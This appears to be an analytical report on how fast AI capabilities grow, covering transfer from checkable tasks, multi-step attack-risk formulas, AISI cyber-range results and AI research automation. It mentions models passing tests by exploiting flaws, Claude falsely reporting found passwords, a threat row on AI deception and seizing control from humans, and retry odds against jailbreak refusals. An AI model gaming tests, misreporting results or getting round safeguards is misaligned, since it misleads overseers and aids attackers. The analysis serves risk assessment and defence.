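The disagreement about spillover stems from an older one about whether intelligence is one ability or many. Toner quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought in 2025 that reasoning models could become superhuman at code and mathematics and also beat older models in many fields where nobody can check answers automatically. Anthropic's June 2026 account of uniform improvement also implies strong transfer. Toby Ord expects weaker transfer with a lower ceiling.

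One argument that RLVR has a low ceiling is that each check gives the model very little information. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, while a pass-or-fail check on an attempt of 10,000 tokens supplies at most one bit about the whole attempt. That may be enough to make a model use an existing skill more often, but it is a very slow way to teach knowledge the model never had. On this argument, RLVR would get the most out of what pretraining supplied and then level off. The argument's weak point is that nobody knows how much unused ability a pretrained model contains, and the amount presumably rose when pretraining improved in 2026.

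The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, expects even less spillover. He grants that a nation could sensibly pick people for its most important jobs by their results in mathematics, since people who learn mathematics well tend to learn other hard things well. But he thinks it wouldn't get rich by teaching its people mainly mathematics, because too little of the skill carries over to other professions. He suspects that clever people have better brain hardware, rather than a few general tricks that could be taught. He bets that even runaway AI improvement at mathematics and coding would take decades to spread widely through the world economy.

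That bet combines slow learning with slow adoption. A reader who replied to Hanson imagined using AI to make a code library three times faster and having colleagues reject the change because they would first have to understand and trust it. AI could be very capable in that firm and still have little effect. The two delays differ in how they affect risk, because a criminal with a capable model doesn't need to convince cautious colleagues before using it.

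Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and statisticians call whatever the scores have in common a general factor. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. The index is convenient for comparing models over time, but it doesn't test whether one scale is enough to describe their abilities.

Even a very strong general factor would not show whether, or how much, gains in checkable tasks spread to other skills. Suppose four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics, and 50, 52, 54 and 56 in persuasion. The scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the differences between the models, but persuasion improved by only 6 points while mathematics improved by 60. The correlation would be the same if separate teams had produced the two improvements by entirely separate methods,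 because both scores rise steadily over time.

Comparing models released in the same month would remove the effect of time. If the models that were better at mathematics were also more persuasive, that would be some evidence for a shared ability. That ability still might not come from practice, because larger models with better pretraining could be ahead in both skills for the reason Hanson gives for clever people. Only an experiment that changes the practice and holds the rest fixed can separate the effect of practice from the effects of model size and pretraining.

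### Slow progress or poor measurement

The skills easiest to train automatically are also the easiest to measure automatically. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring pushes benchmarks toward clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. Lee adds that workplace goals may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good. A benchmark made of self-contained tasks leaves out these complications.

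For that reason, evidence of acceleration comes mainly from fields with checkable tasks. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Progress on those tasks may also have sped up without anyone noticing. Naam treats the messy tasks as evidence that AI is far less capable than the charts suggest, and he may well be right about the current level. It is harder to say how fast AI is improving at these tasks, because few people measured its performance on them in earlier years.

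Human grading makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose one model produces a useful evaluation design 10% of the time and its successor does so 20% of the time. If 1,000 attempts from each could be graded automatically, the difference would be clear. But if experts have to read every design, they may manage only 20 from each model, and would find about two useful ones from the old model and four from the new. In roughly a quarter of such comparisons, the better model would score no higher than the worse one.

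A strict standard can hide progress too. If staff count only the evaluation designs they would use, a model whose designs improve from hopeless to nearly good enough scores zero both times. METR described models moving from "clearly below the bar" to its edge, a change that such a count would miss.

Errors in measuring performance on checkable tasks can also make the gap look too large. A model can pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it, as the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol's result illustrates. The benefit of coding tools is also getting harder to measure, because many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once. METR (2026) explains that this complicates measures based on how long each task takes.

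A fair comparison of growth would give the same judgement tasks to several generations of models and have human experts score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Old models would need to answer again alongside new ones, because graders' standards drift. Until someone does this at scale, a flat score on a judgement task may mean that the skill has stalled, or that it has improved a lot while graders have become stricter.

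## Breaking a threat into the skills it needs

Most serious threats require several kinds of work, and AI may be improving quickly at some kinds and slowly at others. How fast a threat grows depends on which kinds it requires and how they combine.

Safety engineers face a similar problem when they assess a nuclear plant. They list the events that would have to happen before an accident hurts anyone and estimate the probability of each. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt this approach to AI at the research organisation SaferAI. They calculate risk as

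risk = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Murray and colleagues argue that company safety frameworks, which set thresholds for what a model can do, measure only the source of a risk. A model may be excellent at one part of an attack without making the whole attack more likely to succeed, and two abilities that seem harmless separately may be dangerous together. SaferAI has tested the method extensively only on cyberattacks, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that it suits diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

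### Five questions about each kind of work

The first question is whether a program can check the result. If it can, developers can train models on the task directly, and an attacker can tell a good attempt from a bad one. In early 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that AI agents had become much better at adapting to their mistakes but still struggled without clear feedback.

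Some tasks are easy to check but hard to practice at scale. Anyone can see whether a rocket reached orbit, but nobody can launch a million rockets to train a model. Work that involves people has the same difficulty. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives the example of an agent that learns from live phone calls. Each call costs money, and the agent can't take back a bad one.

Some work depends mainly on recalled facts, which models learn largely in pretraining. Checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as producing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) confirms an earlier finding that models can improve themselves on Sudoku, where a finished grid is easy to check, but not on factual recall. A model with a search tool can look up public facts, so recall matters most for knowledge that is hard to look up.

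Physical work is slow and uses up materials. Wei says progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical world because digital iteration is faster. Some work also needs other people's cooperation, and people can refuse, lose interest or call the police.

The table applies these questions to five threats. The answers are judgements about typical cases, and many attacks will differ from them.

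| Threat | Broad kinds of work | Can a program check it? | Can a model practise it at scale? | Does it rest on recalled facts? | Does it need physical work? | Does it need others' cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | Finding flaws, writing code, avoiding notice, profiting from access | Mostly | Yes, on simulated networks | Partly | Rarely | Sometimes |
| AI research automation | Writing code, running experiments, choosing directions | Code and short experiments, yes; directions, no | Small experiments, yes; the largest training runs, no | Partly | Little, apart from building data centres | Little, beyond access to computing power |
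| Biological or chemical misuse | Planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work | Rarely without an experiment | Hardly | Heavily | Yes | Often, from suppliers |
| Mass persuasion | Writing messages, choosing audiences, reaching them | Quick reactions, yes; lasting beliefs, no | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, from audiences and platforms |
| Taking control from humans | Long-range planning, deception, technical work, gaining resources and allies | Technical parts only | Technical parts only | Partly | Probably, in the end | Probably, for a long time |

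CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, broadly supports three of the rows. Cyber operations happen entirely online, and training favours the skills they need. Propaganda needs an audience and a way onto the platforms, and biological work needs materials and experiments.

The last row has the weakest support. *Verifiability* lists strategic and creative tasks among those that lag, but Karpathy wrote it in November 2025, before pretraining accelerated, and this was a general observation without measurements.

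AI research automation differs from the other four because it doesn't lead to one particular kind of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures it by how much it speeds up AI progress. If it succeeds, it could raise the success rates in every other row.

### How the steps multiply

When an attack needs every one of its steps to work, its chance of success is the product of their success rates:

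success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here p₂ is the chance that the second step succeeds once the first has succeeded, and so on. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If three of the steps are checkable and AI raises their success rates to 95%, the attack's chance of success rises to about 21%. Even if those three steps become perfect, it can't exceed 25%, because the other two still work only half the time.

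A second threat also starts with a 3% chance of success but has five checkable steps, and the same improvement raises its chance to 77%. That progress in AI has made the second threat about 25 times as likely to succeed, and the first about seven times as likely. The gap will keep growing, since the first threat is already close to its ceiling.

The two steps that stay at 50% are bottlenecks, which limit the whole chain however good the other steps become. Raising all three checkable steps from 95% to 100% would add less than four percentage points to the chain's overall chance of success, while raising just one bottleneck step from 50% to 75% would add almost eleven.

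Bottlenecks can also be defined by the resources a step takes. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that counts any step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's resources. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities, which they think may work for more kinds of risk. The two definitions can give different results. A step that always works but takes an expert six months doesn't lower the probability of success. If AI cut that step to a day, the chain formula would give the same answer, but the number of attempts could rise enormously.

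### Cheap retries

An attacker who can afford to fail may simply try again. The earlier calculation for 1,024 attempts at one problem applies here too. With n independent tries that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the original 3% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, and at 21% per attempt, that chance is about 91%. A bottleneck that seems reassuring for a single attempt therefore offers much less protection against a persistent attacker.

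Retrying each step separately helps even more. With ten independent tries at every 50% step, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole chain 99.5% of the time. But if the attacker can retry only the three checkable steps, the chain succeeds just under 25% of the time. Retrying a step the attacker is mediocre at can therefore help as much as mastering it, provided that a failed try does little to set the attacker back and the attacker can tell when the step has worked.

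Repeated attempts help more when there is a reliable way to check the results. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reports that with a perfect checker, the chance of finding a correct answer can approach 100% as the number of tries grows. With majority voting, which picks the most common answer, the chance stops improving because the model can't distinguish correct answers from plausible wrong ones. An intruder knows at once whether a login worked, while someone who wants to change a country's politics may wait years and still not know whether the campaign made any difference.

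Retries also have costs that the formula omits. A failed intrusion can alert the defenders, and a failed experiment uses up materials.

### Where the formulas mislead

The chain formula is exact only if each rate is conditional on success at the earlier steps. People often multiply average rates instead, which can be badly wrong when the same skill helps at every step. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all attackers are experts who succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half are beginners who succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying it across five steps gives 3%. The true figure is about 30%, because the experts complete all five steps 59% of the time and the beginners almost never do. Anterola and colleagues try to avoid this error in their biological model by estimating separate rates for each type of attacker.

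Correlation between tries, however, makes retries less useful, because a model that fails once at a task will often fail again for the same reason. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in 83% of sets of repeated runs in METR's data, either every run succeeded or every run failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) calls the independence assumption in METR's original statistical fit "certainly wrong", but adds that METR's success curves may still be right.

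For example, suppose a model always fails against nine in ten targets and succeeds in 31% of its attempts against the rest. Its average success rate is about 3%. Ten attempts on one randomly chosen target have only about a 10% chance of at least one success, compared with 27% if every target were equally vulnerable. One attempt on each of ten different targets raises the chance to about 27%. An attacker who will accept any victim therefore gains much more from repeated attempts than one who needs a particular victim.

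An AI agent's risk of failure may also fall as a job proceeds, which would make long operations easier than if the risk stayed constant. Ord (2025) proposed a constant risk in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Under that model, an agent that finishes half of its one-day jobs would finish a quarter of its two-day jobs. He has since changed his mind, and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk falls.

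Zhao shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish whether an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk appear to fall even if it is constant within every task, because the longer tasks that agents still finish are mostly the easy ones. When he compares repeated runs from METR's first set of tasks, the results for five leading models are evidence against a falling risk, but only under assumptions that he says can't be verified from the data. On the second set, the answer depends on how METR estimated human working time.

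Scoring each step as a success or failure loses information too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI's companion paper, points out that preparation may always "succeed" but vary greatly in quality, which affects everything that follows. AI may also help an attacker plan the whole operation, and that help doesn't belong to any single step. And a list of steps based on past attacks will miss an entirely new kind of attack.

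### Getting around a bottleneck

The simplest way around a bottleneck is to find a person who can do the missing work. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder that is already partly built when the attacker starts using AI. Criminal groups, laboratories and governments may already have money, equipment and trained staff, so they need less help from AI.

In the example with three checkable steps, AI raises a beginner's chance from 3% to 21%. Suppose a trained practitioner is no better than the beginner at those three steps but succeeds 90% of the time at the other two. The same AI raises the practitioner's chance from 10% to 69%. Both chances grow about sevenfold, but the practitioner gains 59 percentage points and the beginner 18. A test that uses only beginners could therefore miss most of the added danger.

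The order of the steps also matters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a study of how firms divide ordinary work between people and AI, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) find that the gains from automation depend on whether the steps AI can do are next to each other. A firm can even benefit from giving AI a step that a person does better, if AI can handle the steps before and after it. By the same logic, an attack whose checkable steps all come first needs a human partner only at the end. If checkable steps alternate with physical ones, the attack needs someone throughout, and that person may make mistakes or back out.

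Attackers can also have a choice of routes, where any one method is enough to get past a step. If two independent methods each work half the time, the chance that at least one works is 75%. With two such methods at each of the two bottlenecks, the ceiling in the five-step example rises from 25% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues warn that assuming such a step has only one route understates the risk.

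Bottlenecks can also weaken over time. Anterola and colleagues note that physical steps in biology hold back the whole chain only while they remain physical, and that laboratory automation is already lowering some of those barriers. Other work becomes checkable once somebody builds a simulator. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an automatic way to build practice tasks for models that operate a computer through its screen. Each task comes with a starting state, a finished state and a program that must reject the first and accept the second. A further stage tests the program for faults, since it might accept the finished example without checking for what the instructions asked.

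Simulators probably work best where the real setting is itself software. A copy of a company network can behave almost exactly like the original, but a simulated voter is only a guess at how real voters would respond. A model that practises on simulated voters may learn arguments that don't work on real ones.

### What the table predicts

If the table is roughly right, the threat from cyber intrusion should grow fastest, and the growth should show up in complete operations as well as in separate skills. Attackers often lose little when an attempt fails, and few steps need a human partner.

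In AI research, coding and short experiments should speed up much more than research as a whole. This gap should shrink if models get better at choosing what to study, or if running many short experiments is a good substitute for choosing well.

For biological and chemical misuse, scores on written tests should rise well ahead of success in the laboratory, and trained people should gain more from AI help than beginners do. Strong results from beginners doing real laboratory work with 2026 models would count against this prediction.

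AI will probably improve faster at winning an argument or a donation than at making lasting changes to what large numbers of people believe. Reaching an audience will probably remain the harder part, so organisations that already have one should benefit most.

The technical skills needed to take control from humans should improve faster than long-range planning and the ability to keep allies. This prediction depends more than the others on how well practice in checkable tasks transfers to other skills. If it transfers strongly, or if better pretraining improves planning directly, the last row of the table could change even if no one builds a simulator for it.

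## Estimating growth in cyber offence

Tests of models from 2026 fit the prediction that cyber offence would grow quickly, both in separate skills and in complete break-ins. The evidence on how criminals and governments use these models is patchier, and so far it mostly shows that attacks have become more frequent rather than more sophisticated.

### Why hacking is easy to practise

Security professionals have long trained on puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, which is too long to guess. A program can compare the player's answer with the real flag in a fraction of a second and at almost no cost, which is the kind of check RLVR needs.

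Larger exercises use a cyber range, a simulated network that people or models can attack without harming anyone. Software can restore the range after each attempt and run many copies at once. A program can also confirm each stage of a long attack, such as gaining control of one computer and then another, so a model that never finishes can still earn credit for getting further than before.

Companies publish little about their training, so outsiders can't tell how much training in cyber offence the leading models get. Some of the models' skill probably comes from ordinary programming, since finding mistakes in unfamiliar code helps with both repairing and attacking it.

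Practice on a cyber range improves a model only at what the range's designers score. If an attack that sets off every alarm scores as well as a stealthy one, the training doesn't teach stealth. A range also has no victim who must decide whether to pay a ransom.

### The cyber time horizon

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its cyber time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In each task, which is self-contained, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

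In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. To turn a doubling time into growth per year, divide 12 by the number of months and raise 2 to that power:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Over two years, the first rate gives eightfold growth and the second about 34-fold. The second estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

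Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then scored far above both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would have taken that to about 40 minutes by April. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model for hacking when it came out, so the trend for leading models was somewhat higher, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

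These results also reached the limit of what the suite can measure. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for the six longest tasks. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what the models can do. AISI found that without the token limit, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The series is therefore good evidence of fast growth up to February 2026 and of a jump in April, but it isn't enough to tell whether the jump started a new trend.

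The cyber horizon was also growing no faster than the horizon for general software work. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. Models may have improved this quickly at hacking just because they were getting better at code, without any special effort to improve their hacking.

### From puzzles to whole networks

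A real attack links many steps across several computers. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates such an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also finished a second range, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

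Under the chain formula, a small improvement may be enough to double a model's completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would take a success rate of about 96.3% at each step, and finishing 6 times in 10 would take about 98.4%. A range can therefore go from unsolved to routinely solved while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still do this much better by luck nearly one time in five.

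AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route to the goal. AISI gave the models only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research systems.

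On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's two newest models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would still have a 28% chance of twelve successes in a row, so these counts don't show that either model would always succeed. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

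*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) notes that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Test developers now have trouble staying ahead of the models for even one round of testing.

Tests on real software and hardware also show large gains, though models still fail many challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the model's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, the top category. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels evidently don't match what models find difficult. It would therefore be rash to assume that models will take several years to solve Elite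 challenges.

### Reinforcement learning or better pretraining

Cyber skill grew fastest in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining also sped up. AISI dates its 4.7-month trend from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 but doesn't say what caused the trend.

Later training is the better explanation for growth up to early 2026. The base models behind OpenAI's products barely improved at predicting code between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, while the cyber horizon doubled every few months. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, predicted OpenAI's code about as well as GPT-5.5 did. But no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, while GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. If the two base models were about equally good, most of that difference must have come from reinforcement learning, better supporting software and more computing time per task.

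The improvement between versions of Mythos Preview also suggests this. The later version probably had more training after pretraining, although AISI doesn't say what Anthropic changed.

There is stronger evidence that pretraining drove the gains of autumn 2026. The base model of GPT-5.6 Sol had a log-perplexity of about 0.82, and OpenAI associates transformative cyber ability with base models below 0.8. Sol's successors always solved Zero Energy, which Sol had failed every time. But OpenAI chose the 0.8 threshold after seeing what its models could do, and it presumably also improved its reinforcement learning between Sol and its successors.

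The two causes also reinforce each other, because a better base model sooner produces the first successes that RLVR needs. It may therefore make little sense to give each cause a percentage of the credit. Forecasts depend more on whether the pretraining gains of 2026 were a backlog that OpenAI has now used up. If so, cyber skill should grow more slowly from here. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI wrote in its December blog post that it had no evidence of a coming slowdown. However, a few months of very fast progress wouldn't provide such evidence even if a slowdown were coming.

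### Why solving a range is not the same as breaking into a company

Success on a range does not establish success in the real world, though people often read these results that way. AI beat a hardened company network in all 23 runs of one test, but this does not show that it can break into every company. The test differed from a real attack in several ways, not all of which made the test easier.

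| In Zero Energy | In real organisations | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated protection, but no people watching | Some have a security team that investigates alarms | Easier |
| A configuration error gave the models access to internal services from the start | An attacker usually has to get in first | Easier |
| AISI turned off one important Windows protection | Practice varies | Easier than the best-run networks |
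| The developer's safeguards were off | Public versions refuse many requests | Easier |
| No staff and no forgotten old systems | Plenty of both | Probably harder |
| No cloud services | Most organisations depend on them | Unclear |

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. In an NCSC post quoted by Help Net Security, he writes that it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

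Stealth is the largest gap in the evidence. AISI's earlier ranges had no penalty for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had nobody responding to them. If an attack takes 32 steps and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each one, even an attacker who makes no technical mistakes would finish unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19).

Whether that protects the victim depends on how fast each side moves. The security researcher Florian Roth points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline takes an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so a competent team on duty would have had time to interrupt most of those runs if it noticed them. It would not have time on a badly protected network, where an intruder can go from first access to stolen data in minutes.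 So good defences help partly by slowing the attacker enough for people to act.

### How OpenAI classifies its models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds called High and Critical for cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, the first time it had done so at a launch. In August it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it classified the model as Critical.

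OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy resembles the second, except that the target was simulated. Irregular's tests on real products are closer to the first, and the model's results in those tests were mixed.

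The seven months from High to Critical can't be read as a growth rate, because OpenAI applied the High label without being sure that the model qualified, and High covers a wide range of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol was still rated High when it failed every run of Zero Energy.

The classification also describes what a model could do without safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it trained to refuse forbidden cyber requests, refused 91.5% of test prompts designed to get around that training, up from 59% for Sol. If every prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so a persistent attacker may lose access first. These safeguards won't help once a model of similar ability is free to download.

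### How soon anyone can download the same skills

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run or modify the models. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as leading closed models released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it matched a leading closed model released about seven months earlier. Open-weight models released during most of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

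If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that lags by four to seven months has a horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter. That is a modest handicap for an attacker who can retry, and retries can be very cheap. At advertised prices, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but did not get as far through the range as Sonnet 4.5.

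Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. Astra was released in September, so the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured between closed and open models would put their arrival between January and April. But AISI measured that lag using closed models from before the jump of April 2026, and it cautions that open models may not repeat the jump on the same schedule.

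Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, gives some reason to expect a longer wait. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found it significantly behind the latest closed models. It was still ahead of GLM-5.2, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the development of attack code or offensive operations.

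### What attackers have done so far

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, and according to Anthropic, Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. The campaign shows that a capable group could hand most of the labour to AI in 2025, when models were much weaker than in late 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so a real intrusion no longer requires a human attacker.

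Ordinary criminals now use agentic offensive frameworks, programs that connect a language model to standard hacking tools and let it plan, try and adjust. Many began as legitimate tools for testing a customer's defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the agency received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined, or more than six times the monthly average for that period.

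Some of the increase may come from better reporting, because the agency published guidance on such attacks that month and victims learned what to look for. But a sixfold rise is hard to explain by better reporting alone.

The NCSC found that the attacks exploit no new weaknesses and that the tools give attackers nothing they couldn't already get. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, likewise reports that the frameworks add speed and scale but no new tactics. Attackers often pair them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The growth in attacks in late 2026 therefore reflects falling costs and more convenient tools at least as much as the abilities that AISI measured on Zero Energy. Criminals may still have little access to the most advanced skills.

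SaferAI's formula multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, but there is good evidence only for the number of attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that one security firm counted 8,105 computers running such frameworks, though some of them presumably belong to legitimate testers. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents in the United States but has not given a number. According to an FBI account relayed by The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), attackers who compromised the software company ConnectWise in October tried to log in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. This figure counts attempts and gives little indication of how many customers were harmed.

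Losses are even harder to estimate. An attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November disrupted some online services but not regular payments. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the department had no evidence of lost customer data, and the prime minister's statement that AI tools appeared to be involved was not a forensic finding.

The NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026 are a useful baseline, as they cover attacks of every kind and end just before the rise. The agency received 1,831 reports and classed 80 of the attacks (4.4%) as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. If AI mainly adds low-effort attacks on weak targets, next year's reports should rise steeply and this share should fall. If reports rise steeply and the share holds steady, the number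 of nationally significant attacks will have risen just as steeply.

### Stealth, money and the choice of victims

Help Net Security reports that current frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed and are likely to fall for decoys set by defenders. Training that rewards only success would produce this behaviour. An attacker who has thousands of possible victims and doesn't mind losing most of them would also choose it, though a spy who needs access to one particular ministry would have to avoid detection. The behaviour is therefore weak evidence that models can't be stealthy.

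A criminal also earns nothing from access to a network until somebody pays. Either the victim has to pay a ransom or another criminal has to buy the data, and the money has to reach the attacker without the police tracing it. These steps depend on other people, and no range tests them. Extortion gangs already know how to collect the money and use the frameworks, so cheaper break-ins probably help them more than they help newcomers.

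Lower costs also change who is worth attacking. Suppose one attempt in twenty succeeds. A gang that pays a skilled person $2,000 for each attempt has to make $40,000 from each success to break even. At $168 per attempt, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, the gang needs only $3,360. Many small firms could pay that much. Roth argues that such firms used to be safe from close attention because skilled attackers were scarce and went after richer targets, and that being small or obscure no longer protects them.

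## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

Better hacking tools mainly threaten computer networks, but faster AI research could improve every skill that developers know how to train, including hacking. It therefore matters more for what it speeds up than for any direct harm. For example, a skill that doubles every eight months grows eightfold in two years. If AI doubled the pace of research and the skill improved twice as fast as a result, it would double every four months and grow 64-fold in the same two years.

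Faster research could also help skills that now lag, such as negotiation and long-range planning, but only if researchers find new ways to train or grade them. If they mostly use the extra speed to run more RLVR on code, the lagging skills will fall further behind.

### Which parts of research a program can check

OpenAI tracks what its researchers ask coding agents to do, using a framework from Epoch AI that splits AI research into six phases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists the phases as choosing directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings.

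The middle phases are the easiest to check. For example, to train the same model in less time, an agent can rewrite the code that moves data between chips, run it for ten minutes and measure the speed, while a second program confirms that the results haven't changed. Benchmark scores also provide quick feedback. But no program can determine whether training speed was the right problem to work on, or what a surprising result means. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents in every phase but rarely used them for high-level planning.

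The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain from the work that it does. If people do the steps one after another, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of researchers' time that originally went into work AI can't speed up, and k is how many times faster AI makes the rest. If h is one half and AI makes the other half eight times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the other half took no time, research would be only twice as fast. The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they may run many more experiments if each one takes less work, which would make the gain larger.

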